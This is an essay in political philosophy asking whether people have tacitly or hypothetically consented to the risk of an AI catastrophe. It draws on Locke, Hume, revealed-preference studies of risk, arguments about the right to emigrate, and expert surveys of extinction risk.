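# Tacit and Hypothetical Consent to Catastrophic Technological Risk

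## What does it mean to say that people have accepted a risk?

Consent is one of the main ways people make it permissible for others to endanger them. When a patient consents to surgery, for example, the surgeon may do things that would otherwise wrong the patient. If advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can cause a catastrophe, the companies that build it expose nearly everyone alive to that risk, and almost nobody has expressly agreed to bear it. Two kinds of argument try to make up for the lack of express consent. Arguments from tacit consent claim that people have agreed through their conduct, for example by keeping silent or by staying in a society that depends on risky technology. Arguments from hypothetical consent claim that people would agree if they were impartial or knew all the relevant facts.

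Defenders of both families must answer a complaint made by Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. In a podcast that the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quoted in the South African news site Daily Maverick in February 2026, Harris said that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He added that the leaders of the top AI laboratories believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that all of humanity dies, and that they are willing to take the bet. Harris named no laboratory leader in that passage, so the 20% should be treated only as his account of what they believe.

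He then asked whether these leaders had consulted eight billion people, and whether those people even know what the leaders believe. Someone who defends the laboratories can grant that nobody asked and still reply that people accept many risks without being explicitly asked. It is harder to answer the second question this way, because not knowing what the leaders believe would count against even an agreement that everyone had signed.

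Part of the trouble is that "accept" has a weaker and a stronger sense. A commuter who breathes exhaust fumes every morning without complaining accepts them in the weaker sense, by putting up with them. Philosophers call this acquiescence, and it may or may not amount to consent. A climber who hires a guide accepts the danger of a fall in the stronger sense, because her agreement changes what the guide may do, and only this sense answers Harris.

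### What consent does and when it counts

Consent, in this stronger sense, is an act by which a person gives up a claim against being treated in a certain way, so that the treatment no longer wrongs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, an entry mainly about medicine, describes consent as one person's agreement to another person's doing something to her, under a certain description. She gives up her claim only against what fits that description. A man who lets a physician examine him for cancer has not agreed to let the physician photograph him for a textbook, even during the same visit.

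Consent has this effect only when it is valid. Bioethicists usually count it as valid when the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information and agrees voluntarily. Small children and unconscious people lack this capacity, and agreement under coercion is not voluntary.

Information is the most disputed condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law has used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her values. Some philosophers require that the patient actually understand the facts; others think it enough that she had a fair opportunity to understand them. There is more agreement that lies and deliberate concealment spoil consent, whereas ignorance that stems purely from the early stage of research does not.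 A volunteer in a first drug trial can consent to side effects that nobody can yet predict, provided that the researchers tell her how little they know. Uncertainty about the dangers of AI would therefore not by itself make consent impossible, but developers would spoil consent if they privately expected a far worse outcome than they admitted in public.

The same conditions apply whether or not a person speaks. Express consent is given in words or by a sign whose purpose is to give it, such as a signature. Tacit consent is given by conduct or silence that, in the circumstances, expresses agreement. The encyclopedia's example is a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Both know what her silence means, and she could easily pull her arm away. Her consent is as real as if she had signed a form. Because tacit consent is a kind of actual consent, anyone who alleges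 it has to point to something that a particular person did or did not do.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person never gave but would give under stated conditions. Doctors who operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency often speak of "presumed consent", which can mean two things. It can mean that the patient has presumably already agreed tacitly. Critics call this a fiction, and the encyclopedia entry agrees, since a person does not consent to organ removal merely because she carries no card forbidding it. It can also mean that the patient would have agreed if she had been able to decide. This second claim may well be true, and a doctor can support it with evidence about the patient's values or about what most people want. But the patient still has not given up her claim, so if the operation is permissible, it must be for some other reason.

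There may be a justification other than consent. A defender of automatic organ donation could argue, without appealing to consent, that the benefit to the recipient is huge and the harm to the dead donor slight. Developers of AI could likewise appeal to the good the technology will do. Such arguments have to be judged on their own merits, and anyone who makes them concedes that some people will bear a risk they have not agreed to.

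### Why risk is a hard case

Consent can waive a person's claim against a risk only if the person has such a claim, and it is not obvious that people have a claim against a mere chance of harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall seriously ill. Each worker either has the bodily traits that make the toxin dangerous to him or lacks them. Perry argues that the 25% figure reflects our ignorance of which men have those traits, and that the risk is not an additional harm to any of them. He still thinks that imposing a risk on people, by acting in a way that exposes them to a chance of harm, can infringe their rights, because they have an interest in the security of their basic interests as well as in the interests themselves. Steigleder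 also thinks that imposing risks is morally significant. In his view, everyone has a right not to bear a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at some risk.

The limits are needed because almost everything people do endangers somebody. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example that driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian is wrong, but driving with a 1 in 1 billion chance is acceptable, since otherwise nobody could drive at all. If everyone exposed to a risk could forbid it, a few refusals could stop everyone else, and the article predicts "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions, which are to count a risk as a rights violation only above some threshold of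 probability, or to let people impose risks but require them to compensate those whose rights they infringe. The paper finds serious practical problems in both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Writers who think consent matters, but see that nobody can get express consent from every pedestrian, therefore have a strong motive to find consent in people's conduct or in what they would say if asked.

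The motive is understandable, but the problem of paralysis shows only that we cannot require everyone's express consent for every risky act. Some risks may still be grave enough to require it. The driving example suggests this, since the driver with a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone cannot excuse himself by saying that all driving is dangerous.

Technology also tends to expose people other than those who agreed to the risk. Green points out in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, while nobody asks the bystanders whom the car might hit. The buyer's signature may release the manufacturer from the buyer's own complaints, but it cannot release the manufacturer from a bystander's.

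### How catastrophic AI risk differs from driving

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a loss of comparable scale. Nearly everyone alive bears this risk. Nobody can measure how large it is, but several groups have asked experts how large they think it is.

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, close to the figure that Harris attributes to laboratory leaders. About half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter at 25%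 or more. However, only about one in ten of those invited replied, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, and the question also covers outcomes that leave people alive. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something more immediate.

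Other surveys cover smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI comes to match or surpass the best humans. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts much smaller outcomes as catastrophic, such as those that kill more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The 272 experts surveyed gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities lead to such an outcome within five years. A person who accepted the risk of a disaster on this smaller scale would not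 thereby have accepted the risk of extinction, so it matters which kind of catastrophe an argument from consent is about.

Some people who work on AI also give high figures. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he said he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he rated the risk from today's models as low.

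Individual estimates vary very widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." An insurer can price the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of earlier crashes, and engineers who assess a power station can at least study the failure rates of its pumps and valves. No comparable record exists for the loss of control over machines more capable than their makers, so it is unclear what probability anyone should disclose to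 the people exposed.

The loss would also be permanent. After a bad accident, a government can close a power station or lower the speed limit, and survivors can withdraw their support. Medical ethics gives research participants the right to withdraw at any point. After extinction, nobody would be left to change their mind, and if humans permanently lost control, people could still change their minds but could no longer act on the decision.

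Nor could anyone compensate for the loss. Endörfer, writing about theories that justify risks by what each person could accept, argues that compensation for harm is likely to play an immensely important role in any fair compromise over dangerous activities that benefit society. For example, drivers carry insurance, and the operator of a plant can pay its neighbours. But compensation cannot solve the problem of paralysis when the harm would destroy both the people who owe the payment and the people who are owed it.

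Finally, these risks differ in who bears them. A power station mainly endangers the people who live near it, and a planning authority can identify them and hold a hearing. Drivers endanger one another, so most people exposed to the risk also impose it and benefit from driving. Advanced AI would endanger people who have never used it, infants, and citizens of countries with no say over the companies developing it. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers, governments and other governance bodies.

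This near-universal exposure helps both sides of the dispute. It makes Harris's complaint more serious, because so many people could lose everything because of a decision made by others. It also makes unanimous express consent impossible to get, since some of the eight billion will always refuse and infants cannot answer. Those who want to justify the risk by consent therefore have to rely on some other form of it.

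One group of arguments for the claim that people have accepted a risk is based on what they already do. People live in technological societies without objecting, use AI products, and in many cases vote for governments that allow AI development to continue. Defenders of these arguments must show that this conduct expresses agreement to a chance of catastrophe in particular, and that people knew enough and were free to do otherwise. The other group is based on what people would choose if they did not know their own place in the world, or if they were fully informed. These arguments don't require anyone to have actually agreed, but their defenders must explain why a choice that nobody made should permit anything, a difficulty that the philosopher David Enoch has analysed. They must also establish what the imagined people would choose when even experts cannot agree on the odds.

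## Does living in a technological society count as agreeing to its risks?

The best-known argument that people can agree to an arrangement simply by living under it comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, and that only their own consent can put them under a government's power. He also thought that people in a well-run country had a duty to obey its laws, although few had ever promised to. In sections 119 to 122 he tried to reconcile these claims by distinguishing express from tacit consent. He argued that anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws. This includes landowners, lodgers who stay for a week, travellers on the highway and, in effect, anyone within the territory.

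Locke said little about express consent, since he thought nobody doubted what it was. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, takes it to mean consent in spoken or written words, as Locke's contemporaries would have understood it from Thomas Hobbes and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Pufendorf thought words a better sign than conduct, because they make it more likely that both sides know what they are agreeing to and when. He accepted agreements inferred from conduct only where the circumstances all point to agreement, since it would be harsh to bind someone on a slight hint. Locke had read Pufendorf closely, yet his own test is far looser, since it counts travelling on the highway as consent even if the traveller has no thought of agreeing to anything.

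The two kinds of consent also bind people differently. Tacit consent obliges someone to obey the laws for as long as he enjoys the territory, and a landowner who sells his land is free to join another commonwealth or help found a new one. It does not make him a member of the society, and Locke compares him to a guest who must follow the rules of a household while he stays but does not join the family. Only an express promise makes someone a member, and membership is for life unless the government collapses or a public act ends it. The traveller on the highway therefore agrees only to keep the law while he is there.

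### From highways to power stations

Locke was writing about laws, but someone could adapt his argument to technology. Nearly everyone enjoys electricity, modern medicine or computing. By enjoying them, people signify agreement to how their society produces them, which includes letting companies try out dangerous inventions. The agreement covers the dangers as well as the benefits. If this is right, people who live in technological societies have tacitly agreed to bear the risk of an AI catastrophe.

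A person can owe something in return for benefits without having agreed to it. The claim that living in a technological society counts as agreeing to its risks is appealing partly because it seems unfair to accept antibiotics but refuse the risks of laboratories. That concern about fairness falls under the principle of fair play, which is about what people owe for the benefits they receive, not what they have consented to.

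Most people do enjoy technology, but their enjoyment is weaker evidence of consent than it is in Locke's argument. In his case one government has authority over both the highway and the traveller, so using the road has at least some connection to submitting to the law. No single body runs the power stations, the hospitals and the AI companies. A man who takes antibiotics benefits from a drug company's work, and it is hard to see why this should express consent to the risks an AI developer creates, any more than riding along a French road expresses submission to the laws of Holland. A defender could reply that the same universities, investors and permissive laws produced all of these things, which is largely true, but this only supports Locke's original conclusion that people who benefit from a country's laws should obey them.

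The next claim, that enjoying something signifies agreement to it, is already a problem for Locke. The philosopher Eric Mack points out in *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits* that if being in the territory counts as consent, every government in history has had the consent of everyone in its territory. Locke denied this because he thought many regimes had begun in conquest and had no right to rule. The technological version has the same problem. It implies that by riding buses and buying goods delivered by lorry, people who lived in cities in the 1960s agreed to breathe the lead in exhaust fumes. If every technology necessarily had consent, we would learn nothing from hearing that AI has it. David Hume also objected that many people cannot afford to leave their country, and compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's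 *Locke and Hume on Consent* (2024). Later philosophers, notably A. John Simmons, have set stricter conditions for treating silence as consent.

Mack also objects that if a government really has authority over a territory, that authority explains why people there must obey, and their consent adds nothing. He compares this to a guest, Bea, who takes off all her clothes at Abe's house. Abe tells her to dress or leave, and she must do one or the other because it is Abe's house, whether or not she agreed that he could set the rules. The comparison helps an AI developer even less than it helps a government. A power company can set terms for its customers because it owns the grid. An AI developer can set terms for its customers too, but most of the people it endangers are not on its premises or using anything it owns.

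Even if enjoying the benefits did express some kind of agreement, Locke's traveller takes on only a duty to obey the law. A developer who endangers people needs them to give up their claim not to be endangered, and a person can have that duty without giving up that claim. The traveller must follow the rules of the road, but he has not given coachmen permission to run him down, and he can take one who does so recklessly to court. Locke also describes the traveller as being owed protection.

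A defender may reply that obeying the law includes putting up with whatever the law allows, and that the law generally allows companies to develop AI. This may well mean that people who object to AI development must not break into data centres, but a duty not to interfere is much weaker than consent. If the law lets a factory discharge waste into a river, a farmer may have to leave the factory alone and still have a complaint against its owners when the waste kills his cattle.

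Locke offers one better precedent in section 36, where he writes that people tacitly agreed to put a value on money, and that this introduced, by consent, larger possessions and a right to them. Here agreement to a practice does extend to its consequences. However, large estates were a familiar result of using money, and everyone who spent a coin took part in the practice. Someone who switches on a lamp takes no comparable part in building advanced AI, and even experts disagree about what may come of it. Besides, the users of money accepted inequality of property, and Locke treated life quite differently from property.

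Locke also recognized something like the problem of paralysis. He says that if a man had needed the consent of all mankind before he gathered acorns, he would have starved. Locke concluded that the man did not need their consent, rather than that they had tacitly given it. In his view, the man wronged nobody so long as he left enough, and as good, for others. A similar principle for risk would permit acts that leave other people about as safe as before, such as careful driving, without any appeal to consent, but it would not permit a substantial risk to everyone's life.

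### What nobody can hand over

Locke also limited what either kind of consent could achieve. In section 23 he argues that a man has no power over his own life, and therefore cannot give anyone else that power by agreement. This is why a man cannot sell himself into slavery, if that means his master may kill him at will. In section 135 Locke applies the point to legislatures, which have only the powers that their people had to give and so can never have a right to destroy those people. Both passages rest on his belief that human beings are God's property and should live for as long as God pleases.

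It is unclear how much this forbids. Locke could be read as ruling out only arbitrary power, since he describes a master who may take a man's life "when he pleases", and a company that runs a 10% risk of catastrophe does not claim the right to kill anyone. Locke plainly thought that one person can sometimes have the authority to put another's life in danger. In section 139 he says that a sergeant, though he may not take a penny from a soldier, may order him to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where the soldier is almost sure to die.

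However, Locke says soldiers have to obey the sergeant because the preservation of the army, and through it the whole commonwealth, depends on it. Some people face death so that others can live, but nobody would survive an extinction. Locke also says that the fundamental law of nature is the preservation of mankind, and that no human decision is valid against it. On this wider reading, nobody could validly agree to stake everyone's life for profit, national prestige, or even a much more comfortable life.

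I think the wider reading fits Locke's reasons better, but it leaves defenders of AI development one argument. If advanced AI would lower the overall danger to humanity, for example by preventing deadly pandemics, then building it might help to preserve mankind, and Locke's principles would not obviously forbid it. That justification would depend on whether AI actually makes humanity safer, not on whether people enjoy electricity.

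Many readers will not share Locke's theology and may think that people are free to gamble with their own lives, as mountaineers do. This view removes most of the limit in section 23, but only for a person's own life. In section 116, Locke argues that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, because once grown they will be as free as he is. Likewise, a mother who waived her own claim against an extinction risk could not waive her children's.

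Even the narrower reading raises some difficulty for developers. Locke considered power arbitrary when its holders could follow their own will, without settled and published rules that others could rely on. If Tristan Harris is right that six people are determining the future for eight billion, their power comes close to this, however good their intentions are. Laws that set known limits on what developers may do would make this power less arbitrary, but they would not by themselves show that people had agreed to the remaining risk.

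### Which arrangement deserves consent

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *Obligation and Consent*, published in the mid-1960s, draws a more radical conclusion from Locke's limits. Pitkin observed that if mere presence counts as consent, then consent cannot determine who has to obey, because a tyrant's subjects are present too. They differ from the citizens of a legitimate state in the kind of government they have. Locke also fixes the terms of the agreement in advance, since nobody can validly agree to more than the law of nature allows. On Pitkin's reading, the obligation to obey therefore depends on whether the government keeps within its proper limits, and so is one that people ought to consent to. Whether a particular person has consented makes little difference.

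Mack's view is close to this. He thinks that people have a natural duty to respect one another's lives, liberty and property, and that good laws spell out and enforce this duty. People must obey such laws because of what the laws protect, so consent is unnecessary. He makes an exception for taxes, arguing that nobody in Locke's scheme owes payment for a service he never contracted for. Mack's view makes it harder to use Locke to defend AI developers. Developers would have to obey a law that protected people's lives from reckless AI development even if they hadn't agreed to it, whereas a law that let them endanger those lives would lack what, on Mack's account, gives people a duty to obey.

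On Pitkin's view, a defender would have to show that the arrangements under which companies develop AI deserve people's agreement. Perhaps they do, or could be changed so that they do. But showing this would take evidence about the dangers, benefits and safeguards, and the fact that people have gone on living where they live would not help.

### Reading acceptance off the accident record

In the 1960s engineers began to look for acceptance in statistics instead, seeking a figure for how much risk the public would accept from a new technology. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff describes this figure as perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies. It was attractive because a company whose product's risk fell below it could go about its business without worrying further.

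Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed to find the acceptable balance of benefit and cost by looking at the risks that society already bore. He assumed in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, that society had arrived at acceptable balances by trial, error and correction. Researchers call this method revealed preference because it infers what people want from what they do.

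Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, describe Starr's method. Starr assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them would last long enough to be useful for prediction. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for each of several activities, and separated voluntary activities from involuntary ones. He also compared miners' accident rates with their wages.

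He found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk people accepted appeared to grow with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. People also seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of death from disease.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is involuntary for nearly everyone, so under these rules people should tolerate only a thousandth of the risk they tolerate in activities they choose, for the same benefit. But a defender could use the rule about benefits to offset this penalty. If AI brought ten times the benefit of some voluntary activity, the rule would allow 10³, or 1,000, times the risk, which exactly cancels the penalty. AI could then be as dangerous as the voluntary activity and still count as acceptable.

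The answer depends on the exponent, however, and Otway and Cohen could not reproduce Starr's. When they fitted a curve to his data for voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, but only after they excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, leaving three data points. A tenfold increase in benefit would make about 63 times the risk acceptable under the first exponent and a million times the risk under the second. The two curves also crossed, so voluntary and involuntary risks did not differ by a constant factor of 1,000.

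The other data were no more reliable. Miners' wages seemed to support the third-power rule, but miners receive most of their pay for the work itself. After subtracting $2 an hour for that, Otway and Cohen found that risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. Starr had put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it, but an estimate based on utilities' revenue was no more than about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to such choices, and that simple mathematical laws of this kind probably did not exist. They did not claim that their own figures were correct. They also noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which people citing him often left out.

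Better data would not make the method suitable for assessing extinction risks, because society can find an acceptable balance by trial and error only if it survives the errors.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticized Starr's paper in the *Washington Post* in January 1970. Starr had compared nuclear power with conventional electricity, for which he counted four deaths a year per million-kilowatt station. Lederberg replied that the two risks were different because he could reduce his own risk from ordinary electricity by paying extra for safe wiring and taking care of his appliances. The amount he was willing to spend on this was some measure of what safety was worth to him. He could not buy himself more nuclear safety, and he wrote that he was not sure where he could emigrate.

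Starr complained to Lederberg that he had missed the point. Starr said he had tried only to describe the balance that society had struck and the values implicit in it, not to set or advocate a standard. This is a fair defence of the paper, but if the accident figures only describe the risks people have borne so far, they do not amount to consent to a new one.

### Tolerating and accepting

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tried the alternative of asking people. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how risky each of 30 activities and technologies currently was, how much benefit it brought and how much risk would be acceptable. The researchers also studied nine characteristics of the risks, such as whether people took them voluntarily.

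The participants generally considered current risks too high, and there was little systematic relationship between the risks and benefits they perceived. If society had already found the right balance by trial and error, one would instead expect people to find existing risks broadly acceptable and to see more benefit in riskier activities. A relationship appeared only in the levels of risk that participants would find acceptable, which tended to be higher for more beneficial activities. So Starr may have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to assume that the risks they face already reflect this.

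Seventy-six members of one organisation cannot tell us what Americans in general thought, but they do show that a person can tolerate a risk without accepting it. These women and men had lived with many of the risks for years while thinking them too high, and anyone who had taken their acquiescence for agreement would have been mistaken.

A defender of Starr could answer that behaviour is better evidence than talk. People give up nothing by telling a researcher that cars should be safer, and someone who says that driving is too dangerous and then drives to the shops has perhaps told us more by driving. Despite their criticisms, Otway and Cohen say Starr's method has the obvious advantage of dealing with real decisions and avoiding the artificiality of the laboratory.

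This is a good reply when people can choose between more and less risk at different prices. If miners could move freely between pits and knew the accident rates, we could infer from their choices how much extra pay they wanted for extra danger. Even for mining the evidence is messy, since Otway and Cohen report that smaller coal mines had more accidents but generally paid less. With AI, no one can pay more for a lower personal chance of dying in a catastrophe, so we can't infer from people's purchases how large a chance they would accept. Asking people about this kind of risk is a poor method, but it is better than relying on their behaviour.

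People's behaviour also depends on what they believe about the danger. *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reviews experiments in which people judged how likely something was by how easily they could remember or imagine it. This habit could push people's estimates of AI risk in either direction, because nobody can remember a human extinction but films have made one caused by machines easy to imagine. The paper also reports that average yearly losses on American flood plains kept rising even though the government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936. Apparently the dams gave residents a false sense of security, and they built more on land that a large enough flood would still cover. Someone who applied Starr's method to these residents would conclude that they had accepted the risk of a ruinous flood, when many of them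 probably thought the dams had removed it.

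## Can staying count as consent when there is nowhere to go?

Lederberg wrote that he was not sure where he could emigrate to get away from nuclear power. Hume had made a similar complaint about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). The view Hume attacked appears in Plato's *Crito*, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts, Socrates says that his long residence in Athens shows that he has agreed to obey its laws. Hume asked whether we can seriously say this of a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language or manners and lives from day to day on small wages. He thought the peasant was no freer than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who must "leap into the ocean and perish" to escape the captain's rule.

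Both examples concern what a person would face by leaving. Pomona College's notes on the essay state the premise they need, that consent is valid only if the person has a non-catastrophic alternative. A mugger's victim who says "OK, I'll give you all my money" has no such alternative, and he does nothing wrong if he then escapes. The peasant is better off than the man on the ship, since he would probably face destitution rather than drowning, but Hume denies that either has a free choice.

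Hume also argued that tacit consent depends on belief, since it can occur only "where a man imagines that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to take their staying as evidence of a choice they would deny having made. Even a rich merchant who could easily move to his house abroad may never have thought of his allegiance as something he could withhold. Conversely, a peasant may understand that his government treats staying as agreement but be unable to afford to leave.

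According to Hume, the truest tacit consent to a government comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws. Someone who takes a job on an oil rig after reading its safety record is in much the same position. Hardly anyone is in that position with AI. A woman who thinks a few companies will decide how AI develops does not believe the matter depends on her, so even if she could escape the risk, staying would be little evidence of her consent.

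### Better exits

Locke allowed tacit consenters to leave, and some later philosophers have tried to strengthen that permission. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, argues that Hume showed that hardly any state meets Locke's standard, but did not refute the standard itself. A government could address the point about belief by formally asking its citizens whether they accept membership, or by telling them that it will treat continued residence as approval.

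The burden of leaving is a harder problem, and Dietrich follows the philosopher Harry Beran in addressing it. In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Beran identified consent with accepting membership in the state, and he proposed political reforms to make more people's consent binding. People who refused membership could emigrate, secede if enough of them lived in the same area, or move to a territory for dissenters.

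Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, doubts that emigration, secession or a territory for dissenters would help most people. Emigrants need another country to admit them, and they may have to give up their careers, families and neighbourhoods. Secession is open only to people who live among a majority that also wants to secede. A dissenters' territory would have all the drawbacks of emigration, plus the stigma of living there.

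Beran answered the objection that leaving is too hard for staying to count as consent by arguing that people can bind themselves even when the alternative is terrible. Suppose Green will die of an illness unless he goes into hospital, and the hospital admits only patients who promise to follow its rules. Green dislikes the rules and had no say in them, but if he promises to follow them, he must. Likewise, if only one operation can save him, he can still consent to it. Beran thought the power to make such promises increases Green's freedom because it gives him an option he would otherwise lack.

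If this is right, a catastrophic alternative does not always rule out consent. Someone might say that humanity is in Green's position, because people are dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building such AI to risky surgery.

Klosko agrees that Green must keep his promise, but denies that an extra option is enough to make a promise free. A gunman who threatens to shoot a woman unless she promises to pay him $10,000 the next day also gives her an extra option. For Klosko, the difference is that the hospital did not cause Green's illness, whereas the gunman created the woman's predicament to get her promise. If an agent of the hospital had infected Green with a virus only that hospital could cure, and the hospital then demanded half his income for life, his agreement would not bind him. A state that tells its citizens to consent or leave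 is closer to the gunman, since it forces them to choose in order to get their consent.

AI developers are not much like the gunman, because they create a danger in the course of building a technology, not to make anyone agree to it. They also differ from the hospital. If Green refuses surgery, the surgeon leaves him alone and he goes home with the illness he already had. If a woman refuses to bear the risk of an AI catastrophe, the developers carry on, and she is in as much danger as a neighbour who welcomes their work. Her case would resemble Green's only if the surgeon operated on everyone in town, including those who had refused.

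In an example from Pomona College, an army surrenders to avoid being wiped out. Thomas Hobbes thought such an agreement was valid, and the army at least gets something in return, because the victor stops killing its soldiers.

### People who are glad to stay

Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that staying can count as consent even when people have no good way to leave. He borrows an example from Locke, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man cannot leave, but he prefers to stay, so he stays voluntarily. Puryear contrasts him with someone who climbs a tree only because the floodwater below is worse. He guesses that fewer than one in ten people in the United States are there against their will. The rest want to be there, and he thinks it does not matter how hard it would be for them to leave. A. John Simmons, the best-known critic of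 consent by residence, concedes that a woman may freely choose to spend the evening at home when somebody has secretly blocked the doors.

This argument seems to suit AI developers, because almost everyone would rather live on earth than anywhere else. However, a person can stay willingly without agreeing to what goes on around her. Puryear himself says he means only that most people willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. To get from remaining to accepting, he relies on the idea that people should know that remaining counts as consent and that they could avoid consenting only by leaving.

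Staying in a room does not count as consent if the door is locked. Suppose the host lights a stove that leaks fumes. A guest who objects and a guest who doesn't mind will both still be there an hour later, so nobody could tell from their presence which of them had agreed. Conduct cannot express agreement if the person would have had to do the same thing anyway. The host could ask them, but then any consent would come from their answers rather than from their staying.

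### What an exit must do

Staying can express agreement to a risk only if people who disagree can leave. They must have somewhere else to go, be able to bear the hardship of leaving, and no longer be exposed to the risk once they have left.

Writers on government had less reason to list exposure separately, since someone who leaves a country usually escapes its laws, while a danger can follow him much more easily. Even so, Hume observed that princes went on claiming subjects who had settled abroad, and Sharp, writing on the right to emigrate, notes that leaving a state does not necessarily end a person's obligations to it.

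An exit that met all three conditions would make tacit consent possible, but it would not prove that anyone had consented. As Mises Wire points out, Hume's objection that some people are not free to leave does not imply that everyone else has consented by staying.

If a chemical plant stores chlorine on the edge of a town, a tenant who dislikes the danger can rent a flat in the next valley, where a leak will not reach her. Moving may cost a student little but ruin a homeowner who cannot sell because buyers dislike the plant too. The company could help by offering to buy the house at the price it would fetch without the plant. A newcomer who reads the safety reports and then takes a cheap flat beside the fence comes close to Hume's well-informed foreigner, but he would have agreed only to the plant he read about, not to one whose owner has stopped testing the valves. A family that lived there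 before the company has a stronger complaint, because the company's arrival made them choose between living with the plant and moving.

A national nuclear programme is harder to get away from. Someone who objects to every reactor in France has to leave the country, which means finding another that will admit him and bearing the burdens that Hume and Klosko describe. Leaving also protects him less reliably than it protects the tenant. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, fallout contaminated sheep pastures in Wales, more than 2,000 kilometres away. Distance does help, though, and he would escape nearly all of the risk by moving to New Zealand. So there is some case that a rich and mobile person who knows the dangers and stays in France has accepted them, but the case is much weaker for a bus driver with two children at school.

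Leaving a country or giving up AI products does not reduce a person's exposure to catastrophic AI risk. A woman can move to a country that has no AI companies, delete every chatbot from her phone or join a farming community that does without electricity, but extinction or a permanent loss of human control would still reach her. Suppose a government pays her fare, teaches her the new language and matches her old salary. This would remove the obstacles that kept Hume's peasant from leaving his country, but she would be just as exposed to the risk after moving. We therefore cannot infer from her decision to stay whether she accepts the risk. Giving up AI products may still spare her other harms, such as the loss of private data.

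Beran's other exits fail for the same reason. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's distinction between emigrants, who leave a state's territory, and secessionists, who try to move its boundary. Moving the boundary doesn't protect anyone from an extinction risk, since dissenters who seceded and banned data centres in their own territory could still die in a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

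Consent theorists have met a milder form of this problem. Klosko points out that national defence and the rule of law are public goods, which a state cannot easily withhold from residents who refuse to consent. *Revitalizing Consent* argues that a system of exit rights could make most of modern government consensual, but that a fully consensual state may be impossible because the state is partly a public good. Extinction risk is a public bad in the same sense, since developers cannot spare one person from it without sparing everybody.

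Some people could escape a smaller disaster. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI might kill a tenth of humanity but miss a remote island, where a sufficiently wealthy family could live. For such disasters, the main obstacle is again the cost, which almost no one could afford.

### Leaving together

People who cannot escape the risk individually might be able to escape it collectively through a moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. This would remove the source of the danger and could protect everyone for as long as it held. Someone might then argue that a public that could have called a halt, and chose not to, had accepted the risk.

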